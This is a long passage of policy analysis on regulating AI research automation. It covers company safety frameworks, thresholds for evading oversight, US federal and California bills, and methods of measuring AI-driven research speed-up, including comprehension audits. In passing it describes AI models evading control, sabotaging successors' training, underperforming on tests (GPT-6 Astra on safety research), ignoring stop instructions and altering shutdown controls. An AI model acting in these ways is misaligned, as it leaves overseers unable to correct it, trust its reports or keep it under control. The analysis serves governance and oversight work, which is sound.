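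The consequences also became weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which had been in the policy since its first version, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The 24 February rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic justifies this mainly by arguing that the risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others with weaker safeguards continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic also argues that it can't yet specify the right tests or safeguards in detail, so its new policy calls for strong arguments about safety instead of fixed lists of measures.

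The argument about competitors has some merit, but it is weaker for a leading company, whose rivals may mainly be trying to catch up. It also doesn't explain why the test for replacing staff had to become so much harder. A company can keep a low threshold as a warning and attach to it only measures that are practical to take alone.

METR criticized the February report, saying Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. The speed test addresses this criticism. Without that test, Anthropic would not have reached its threshold in November, because Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing the company's staff.

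Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold when it technically had not. He would prefer them to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. In November Anthropic declared the threshold met, and three weeks later it had not changed the wording, which so far is evidence against the first prediction. But a threshold that required a pause would probably have been harder to honour.

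OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, kept self-improvement as a tracked category, and added several "research" categories. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to focus on specific risks and set clearer requirements for reducing them. It also said it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, under conditions that include announcing the change and keeping its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

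OpenAI and Anthropic both make some of their commitments depend on how competitors behave. OpenAI must halt at Critical, but it may loosen its requirements if a rival is careless. Anthropic has no general duty to pause but takes on stricter commitments if its rivals are careful.

### Thresholds for evading oversight

Some frameworks treat evading oversight separately from research ability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in "high-stakes settings" applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and hide what it is doing. Anthropic's worry is that such a system could carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

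Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how people train its successors or with the evidence they use to judge whether those successors are safe. It is therefore the threshold most directly about research automation leading to a loss of control. It can also apply much earlier than the research threshold, because a model can tamper with a training run without being able to replace any scientists.

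Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. In August it raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios reported. It argued in part that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

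In 2025, OpenAI put this subject among the research categories in its voluntary framework, including whether a model can hide its capabilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown. Unlike self-improvement, these categories don't have High and Critical levels, so a model's skill at evading safeguards doesn't by itself trigger the promise to halt. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to meet the Code, does have a risk tier for loss of control.

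Google DeepMind has moved in a different direction. Its September 2025 framework set two critical levels for misalignment. A model reached the lower level when it understood its situation and could get around basic oversight well enough that the company couldn't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reached the higher level when the company still couldn't rule this out while people monitored the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

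Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework combines misalignment and machine learning research in one section. Stealth and situational awareness now have a level in the new "tracked" category, and only the research levels are critical. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security standard that came with them, but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgment with little outside accountability. Combining the two subjects makes sense if the greatest danger comes from a model that is good at both research and hiding. However, a model that is very good at hiding but mediocre at research might now get less attention than it would have under the old critical levels.

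xAI has the simplest test. Its August 2025 framework uses MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies when it is under pressure to do so, and requires a dishonesty rate below one in two. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass.

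## Has any draft law tried to name or define research automation?

Several draft laws have named research automation or self-improvement, and two older state texts covered part of it without using either term. But California's vetoed SB 1047, the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, and the two main federal bills of summer 2026 do not define either one. Some newer proposals would restrict or pause self-improving AI, so a company subject to them would need to know exactly what it had to stop doing.

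### Wording that California and New York dropped

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a "covered model", which broadly meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. The protocol had to describe how the developer's tests dealt with the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or enable a critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

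The same clause covered the use of a model to make "post-training modifications", which include fine-tuning a model, giving it new tools and removing its safeguards. If a model could fine-tune a copy of itself to become better at hacking, the developer's tests would have had to address that possibility. The bill therefore covered one form of self-improvement without using that term.

New York's legislature passed similar wording in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) required a developer to describe its tests for whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. The same sentence required tests for whether the model could "evade the control of its large developer or user".

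Both texts only imply research automation, and in a broader sense than usual. Neither defines "create", and the word "used" doesn't require the model to work alone. An engineer who has a model write the training code for its successor is arguably using it to create another model. On that reading nearly every current frontier model would qualify, so coverage would depend mostly on the condition about harm. The developer would have had to consider whether its model could help someone build a more dangerous one, whether that person was an employee, a customer or a thief.

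Both texts required developers to address research automation, which the current state laws let them leave out entirely. However, neither text set a level of research ability at which a developer had to act.

The first version of the RAISE Act also treated a company's own use of a model as deployment. It exempted "training or developing the frontier model" and evaluating that model "or other frontier models". Since only the second exemption mentions other models, using one model to develop another probably counted as deployment. A company would then have had to publish its safety protocol before starting, and couldn't have gone ahead if that use created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 similarly banned risky uses of a model for anything other than training or evaluating that model. Under the current laws, a model that stays inside the company does not count as deployed.

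When New York switched to California's template in 2026, it kept the phrase about evading control in the definition of catastrophic risk but removed the phrase about creating another model from the text entirely.

The reasons on record are general. When Governor Hochul signed the act, she said it built on California's framework and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. That explains adopting California's text as a whole, but it doesn't address the lost clause. In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern which models the bill covered, not what it required developers to test.

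### From a separate risk to a source of risk

The EU Code changed in a similar way during drafting. The first draft, from November 2024, listed the automated use of models for AI research and development as a type of systemic risk, separate from loss of control. The concern was that this could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models.

By the third draft, in March 2025, the description of loss of control included research automation. The final Code lists it among the things that a loss of control may emerge from, but gives no reason for the change.

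If research automation had remained a separate risk, every signatory would have had to define measurable tiers for it, even a signatory that was sure its models would follow every instruction.

A reasonable case for the final arrangement is that faster research is not harmful in itself, and a risk assessment needs some harm to estimate. But pace was part of the concern in the first draft, and loss of control doesn't fully cover it. A company could stay in control of all its models and still produce new ones faster than anyone outside could test them.

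### Federal tests of research ability

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told the AI Safety Institute, a US government body, to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, behave maliciously by itself, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum did not define research automation and mentioned a version of it only in connection with those other dangers.

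In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum, and ordered a review of everything the government had done under it. His order did not repeal the memorandum by name. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and kept testing models under agreements with developers.

A bill from August 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), would put a similar test into law. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it. They presented it as a direct response to a statement from July called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people who work at leading AI companies had signed it, among them some chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop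 the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

The bill doesn't provide tools for setting the pace. It would help the government find out what the pace is, in three ways:

- The government would assess trends in AI capabilities, including the ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" an AI system.
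- Whenever it agreed with a developer to evaluate a frontier system before release, the evaluation would have to cover that ability.
- The agreement would have to oblige the developer to disclose, on request, how far AI had been involved in building the system. This could include the developer's existing metrics, an estimate of how much of the work AI did "without human review", and the method behind the estimate.

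This is the clearest description of research automation in any of the federal texts, but it is not a definition. "Self-improving" appears only in the bill's title. The phrase "facilitate or conduct" covers everything from finding relevant papers to running a whole research programme, and the bill doesn't specify how much help counts. This vagueness matters less than it would in a law with penalties, because an evaluator can report that a model completed 40% of a set of research tasks without deciding whether that amounts to research automation.

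The phrase "without human review" is the bill's most useful addition because it concerns supervision, which isn't directly measured by the speed of research or the number of staff a model could replace. People are better placed to notice a problem at a company where AI writes 90% of the code and engineers read all of it than at one where AI writes 50% and nobody reads any. But the bill doesn't define "review" either. If a model changes 10,000 lines of training code, a second model checks them, and an engineer reads the second model's one-page summary, one company could count the work as reviewed and another as unreviewed. Companies would have to disclose their method, so CAISI could at least see which choice they had made.

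The bill's main weakness is that CAISI would have to include these terms in any agreement, but no developer would have to sign one. A company that didn't want to reveal how it built its model could refuse the evaluation, and the government would then learn less than it does now. The evaluations also take place before deployment, so a model that a company planned to use only in its own research might never be evaluated. Developers that signed would have to disclose information only if CAISI asked.

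Whitesides argued that the federal government is "essentially flying blind" on how fast companies are automating AI development. The bill would give it more information about companies that already cooperate, but contains no penalties and no power to stop anything.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal bill on frontier AI, doesn't mention research automation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He and his colleagues took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

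The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way as the state laws, including a clause about a model "evading control" of its developer or user. The most notable difference is that its weapons clause also covers cyber weapons. Like the state laws' definitions, it does not include helping to build a successor model.

The bill differs much more in how it treats loss of control. Under the California and New York laws, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act lists "Loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident with no further condition, and drops the injury requirement for stolen or leaked model weights. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, and state whether it involved internal use. Under the bill,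 OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

Since the bill doesn't define loss of control, it could also require far too many reports. The definition matters less in the state laws because they require an injury, and few incidents hurt anyone. The bill has no such requirement, so what a company must report depends entirely on what the phrase means. If a research agent ignores an instruction to stop and keeps working for ninety seconds, a cautious company might report it and a less cautious one might not. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could set the form and procedure for reports, but the bill gives that official no express power to define the term.

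Like the state laws, the bill lets developers set their own thresholds. Each developer's framework must explain how it identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer". But the Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those could include a threshold for research automation, provided the Under Secretary could connect it to catastrophic risk. Developers might challenge such a rule, because the office of Rep. Trahan, a cosponsor, describes the rule-making power as "narrow".

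The bill's framework and reporting duties would apply to more young companies than the state laws do. It classes a developer as "large" if it has at least $50 million in revenue over three years and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that spent $2 billion on training would have to publish a framework under the bill, but not under California's or New York's law.

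### Who would judge whether a framework is good enough

The FRONTIER Act would require a company to hire a licensed verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessment would have to cover the risks of internal use, so the verifier could examine a research model that the company never planned to sell. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new capabilities made its last favourable finding invalid.

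The bill does define the verifier's standard. A company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This test is strange to apply to research automation, because faster research can increase both the benefits and the risk. Suppose a model doubles the speed of a company's research. The company expects its next model to discover valuable drugs a year earlier, and the verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that the next model will evade control and kill thousands of people. The bill doesn't specify how to compare the two, and a company that expects large enough benefits from its products could justify a great deal of risk.

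Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence. Companies would choose their verifier and might well prefer a lenient one. To counter this, the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry and allows the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to be strict, although for a catastrophic risk the evidence might come too late.

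If the verifier recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether this is enough. The bill doesn't expressly require the company to adopt every recommendation, but regulations would specify when it must take corrective action.

### Emergency orders and successor models

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing research automation in its emergency rules. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order could last up to about 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary could limit an order to particular uses, so it could forbid a company to use a model for AI research while still allowing customers to use it for translation.

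An order would also cover any later model "trained, in substantial part, on the outputs, weights, or internal representations" of the restricted one. This would stop a company from avoiding an order by using the restricted model to train a new one.

But training on a model's outputs is only one way for a model to help build another. If the restricted model designed the successor's architecture, wrote its training code and ran the preliminary experiments, but the successor learned from ordinary text written by humans, the order would probably not cover the successor. The Secretary could add the successor by name, but would first need to know about it and show that it was dangerous too.

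The word "imminent" also narrows the bill, which defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one. A model about to break into a power grid would qualify, but it would be hard to present a steady rise in AI's share of research, say from 30% to 60% over a year, as an impending incident, even if it made a later loss of control more likely.

In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and to add language on containing AI models, in response to the Hugging Face incident (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. No full House vote on either the FRONTIER Act or the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act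 is publicly known. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, would rather Congress set up a single joint committee. It argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that the potential threat from automated AI research is urgent enough to justify one.

### Bills that would ban or license self-improvement

Two proposals from September 2026 go much further. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, according to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

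The summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do. One test is whether it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Another is whether it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition does not depend on how people or machines built the system. The pause would therefore stop a company's research whether AI did all of it or none, so the bill does not need to define research automation. The drawback is that the bill would treat a team of human researchers the same as a model that designs its successor alone.

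Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act targets self-improvement more directly. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes it from a summary Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory. Employees who disabled safeguards or shutdown controls would face criminal penalties.

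The effect of this ban would depend almost entirely on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy. In June 2026 the company thought no system had reached that, so a ban using this definition would have stopped nothing. If the term included any model that substantially helps to build the next one, the ban would have stopped much of the work at the leading companies. The EU Code leaves companies to resolve such differences in good faith, but a bill with criminal penalties can't leave them one this large.

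The part about controls is easier to apply, because logs could often show whether a model changed its own shutdown mechanism without permission. It is also closer to loss of control than self-improvement is, since a model can become much more capable while people keep full control of it.

### California's bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, the first day of the California legislature's new session, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that directly addresses research automation, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill as a set of "speed limits".

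The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent checkers would verify the figures (Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*).

Cal OES, the emergency services office that now receives incident reports, would gain the power to intervene if AI were advancing at a pace that could threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). The office could limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require a company to devote a share of its computing power to reducing risks, or delay the internal use of a new model. No other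 measure discussed here would give a regulator a specific power over research automation.

Accounts of the bill's limits on computing power differ. Data Governance Signal describes a cap on the computing power used to build more capable systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a limit on the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement. Cal OES would adjust that limit every quarter.

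The first kind of cap needs no definition of research automation, because a training run uses the same chips whether a person or a model designed it. The second kind needs one to settle, for example, whether 200 experiments count toward the limit if a scientist chose the question but a model designed and ran them. A company near its limit would have a strong reason to credit each experiment to a scientist so that it wouldn't count.

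Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a separate bill that would temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement, and another that would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. The wider package also includes safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). The pause would raise the same problem of definition as Khanna's ban.

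The texts would treat the same company very differently. Suppose it has $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over the past three years. Its unreleased model has run 60% of the experiments for the model's successor, and half of the code it wrote has gone unread.

| Text | Status | Reference to research automation | What it would mean for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Implied | Describe how its tests deal with the model helping to create a dangerous successor |
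| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Replaced in 2026 | Implied | Same, and probably publish the protocol before using the model to build the successor |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced | Named, not defined | If it signs a testing agreement, disclose on request how much AI did and how much nobody reviewed |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Not mentioned | Let a verifier assess any catastrophic risk from the internal use |
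| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Unveiled | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Stop advanced development until the new agency has rules |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced | Self-improvement named | Stop if the work counts as recursive self-improvement, until an agency approves it |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Introduced | Named as something Cal OES could restrict | Report its use of computing power every month and obey any limits |

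### How much state law Congress could override

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and the new Illinois law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan with a time limit, but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its ban on state obligations.

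California could argue that SB 53 imposes no "new" obligations because it has been in force since January 2026, but a court would probably side with the developers. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and a ban on enforcement would have little purpose if it spared every existing law. The sponsor's summary also supports the developers' reading.

The override would take effect immediately, but existing developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework. For part of that year, a company might have no enforceable duty in the United States to have a framework.

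States could still enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on two such laws, so it could probably continue. SB 53's whistleblower protections might also remain in force, because protecting employees is not one of the three areas.

The bill would probably override Becker's monthly reports, which are disclosures about how companies develop models and manage risk, along with the independent checks on them. The clause doesn't obviously cover a limit on computing power, which is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. California might then be able to restrict research automation but not require the reports that would show whether a company had exceeded the limit. Developers would presumably argue that the bill overrides the limit too, because Congress had chosen to allow restrictions only when a catastrophe is imminent. The bill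 makes its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on that ground, but it contains no equivalent rule for the states.

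## Can research automation be measured well enough for a legal threshold?

Research automation can't yet be measured well enough for a law to set a limit on how much it speeds up AI progress. The best estimate so far, for Anthropic, is too uncertain to show whether the company's pace has doubled. A law could instead base its limit on what a model can do, or on how much research it does without human review. Both are easier to measure, but neither shows how fast a company is advancing. A company can also be far over one kind of limit and well under another.

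### What a model can do

A capability test gives a model a task and scores the result. METR's best-known test measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR timed programmers it had hired, then compared models by the length of the tasks they could complete. One task, rewriting a financial program to run on graphics chips, takes a programmer about eight hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 could complete only tasks that take people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could complete tasks that take around three hours.

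Capability tests suit a law in some ways, because an outside evaluator can repeat them and a company can run them before it starts using a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of research automation and rates capability tests among the easiest to carry out. But most existing tests cover software engineering rather than other parts of research, such as choosing which idea to study. Some tasks also come from public sources, so a model may have seen the answers in training.

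Tests also become less useful once the best models solve nearly everything in them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A test that is too easy can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how close it is to a high one, such as being able to replace a company's whole research staff. A law that named a particular test would therefore need to give someone the power to replace that test.

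A model may also do worse on a test than it could, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. A legal limit would give a company a reason to let this happen. If the company has to stop training when its model scores 80, and the model now scores 78, it has little reason to look for the tools and prompts that would add three points.

Even an accurate score may be a poor measure of the pace of research. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic's research as a whole has sped up far less.

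### How much of the research AI does

A law could instead base its threshold on how a company uses its models. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how much AI takes part in major decisions such as starting a large training run, which actions models may take without human approval, and what share of research spending goes to computing. That share should rise as AI replaces staff.

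Whether a company crosses a legal threshold can depend on which level of AI involvement the law counts. Anthropic estimates, using a scale with several levels, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that on the same scale, AI at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic would be well below a 50% limit that counted only the work AI leads, but far above one that also counted the work in which it collaborates.

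OpenAI compares the working time of agents and humans. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Nobody can convert this ratio into a percentage comparable with Anthropic's.

Neither figure shows how much work people review. When Claude "leads" a task, a person supervises and approves the result, but may not have read it. OpenAI comes somewhat closer by tracking how often people step in. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Bodkin and colleagues object that this measure doesn't distinguish people who understood the code from people who only saw that it had failed and told the agent to try again.

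AI also changes which work a company does. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless" as a measure for this reason. Suppose a laboratory's staff run 100 experiments a month, and agents then add 900 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have run. AI does 90% of the experiments, but it has replaced no one and may have barely sped up the research.

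### How much faster people work

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomly assign when people may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools they used are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters because many later estimates rely on asking people how much AI helps them.

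METR (2026) repeated its study with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers who had been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks these results are unreliable and probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and found it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

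This problem will probably get worse. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, and those who refuse are likely to be the ones AI helps most.

Surveys avoid the problem but depend on people's guesses. The 349 technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, compared with 1.3 in March 2025. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Survey results can also be misreported. METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

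Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate. The Decoder reports that the median among 130 of them was a fourfold gain in output, though the company thinks the real number is somewhat lower. Redwood Research also doubts the fourfold figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It estimates that AI progress as a whole would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Anyone setting a legal limit on researchers' productivity would have to choose between these two views.

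Counting code instead of asking people leaves a similar gap. Kwa started with the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one standard economic formula gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8 times. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. It could be even lower if AI simply writes longer programs.

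### How much faster a company advances

The most thorough study of a whole company is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

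These figures cover well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that progress on messier work may have been slower. METR did confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

Showing that AI caused the acceleration is harder. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but considers this very uncertain. Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. AI did little AI research then, so people were responsible for the change. Even so, it would almost have triggered a law that applied whenever the pace of progress doubled, whatever the cause.

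Anthropic also changed its explanation for the gains within months. In spring 2026 it attributed those it could identify in Mythos Preview to "human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. By November it had declared that its own research threshold had been met.

### The same model in two companies

Suppose two companies use the same model, which works ten times as fast as a person on any task it can do. It can do 90% of the research at the first company and 50% at the second, measured by the time people used to spend on that research.

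A project that used to take 100 days now takes the first company 19 days (10 for the part that people still do and 9 for the rest), so its research is about 5.3 times as fast. The second company needs 55 days (50 + 5), so its research is about 1.8 times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a task that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole task can get. Even with an infinitely fast model, the first company's research could be at most ten times as fast as before, and the second's at most twice as fast.

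Overall AI progress speeds up by less than the researchers' work does. If, as Cotra assumes, researchers and computing power matter equally for improving algorithms, algorithms improve faster by a factor equal to the square root of the researchers' speed-up. If algorithms also contribute half of all progress and computing power grows no faster than before, the speed-up in overall progress is the average of that square root and one.

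| Measure | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score on a capability test | Same | Same |
| Share of research the model handles | 90% | 50% |
| Speed of research work | 5.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Speed of algorithmic improvement | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Speed of AI progress | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |

If a law set one limit at AI doing 75% of research work and another at a doubling of AI progress, the first company would be far over the limit on use but clearly under the limit on effect. A third company might have the opposite result if its scientists discovered a much better training method without AI, because its progress could double while models did only 10% of its research.

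The calculation also shows why a company will feel pressure to skip human checks. The first company's people now account for 10 of the 19 days. If they spend those days checking the model's work, skipping the checks would cut the project to 9 days and make the company about 11 times as fast as it was at the start. Anthropic has found that human code review limits its speed, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. A limit on the speed of progress wouldn't stop a company from dropping its checks if it stayed under the limit.

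### What secrecy hides

Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities from public information, but the companies hold the most useful evidence. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report gave the speed-up as less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the company had exceeded two overall. The public statement wasn't necessarily wrong, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it omitted the possibility that the speed-up had exceeded two, which mattered most for a threshold set at two.

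Voluntary access has limits too. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

A regulator with a legal right to the data would avoid these problems, but the uncertainty would remain. METR gave a wide range even after seeing the redacted evidence.

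### Testing the staff instead of the model

Bodkin and colleagues proposed a different kind of threshold in October 2026. Under a "comprehension audit", a company could automate as much research as it liked, as long as the people responsible could explain the results. If they couldn't, the company would have to stop using the work until they could.

The auditors, ideally from outside the company, choose a piece of research, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment. They study it first, then call in the staff responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a doctoral oral exam. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. They have to know how the work was designed, how the code behaves and why they made the main decisions. They also need to know the findings well, but they don't have to explain why the model behaves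 as it does, because nobody in the field can fully explain that.

Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part. The auditors then give one of three grades:

- **Pass:** the team understands everything important, though the auditors may suggest improvements.
- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a less critical area and must fix it by a deadline.
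- **Failure:** the team doesn't understand something important, so the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal releases.

After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Staff could appeal to a review board, and the company could not punish individuals for a failed audit.

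For example, a researcher might have 200 agents search for a better mix of training data. The new mix raises the model's scores, and the researcher approves it. When the auditors ask why the agents removed a set of examples in which an assistant admits to mistakes, nobody knows. That would probably be a failure even if the removal turned out to be harmless.

A fairly small number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If staff don't understand a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. For rarer failures, auditors would have to look for warning signs, such as large changes that someone approved within minutes.

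The evidence that human attention is declining comes mainly from public code. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI projects from 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. The number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes.

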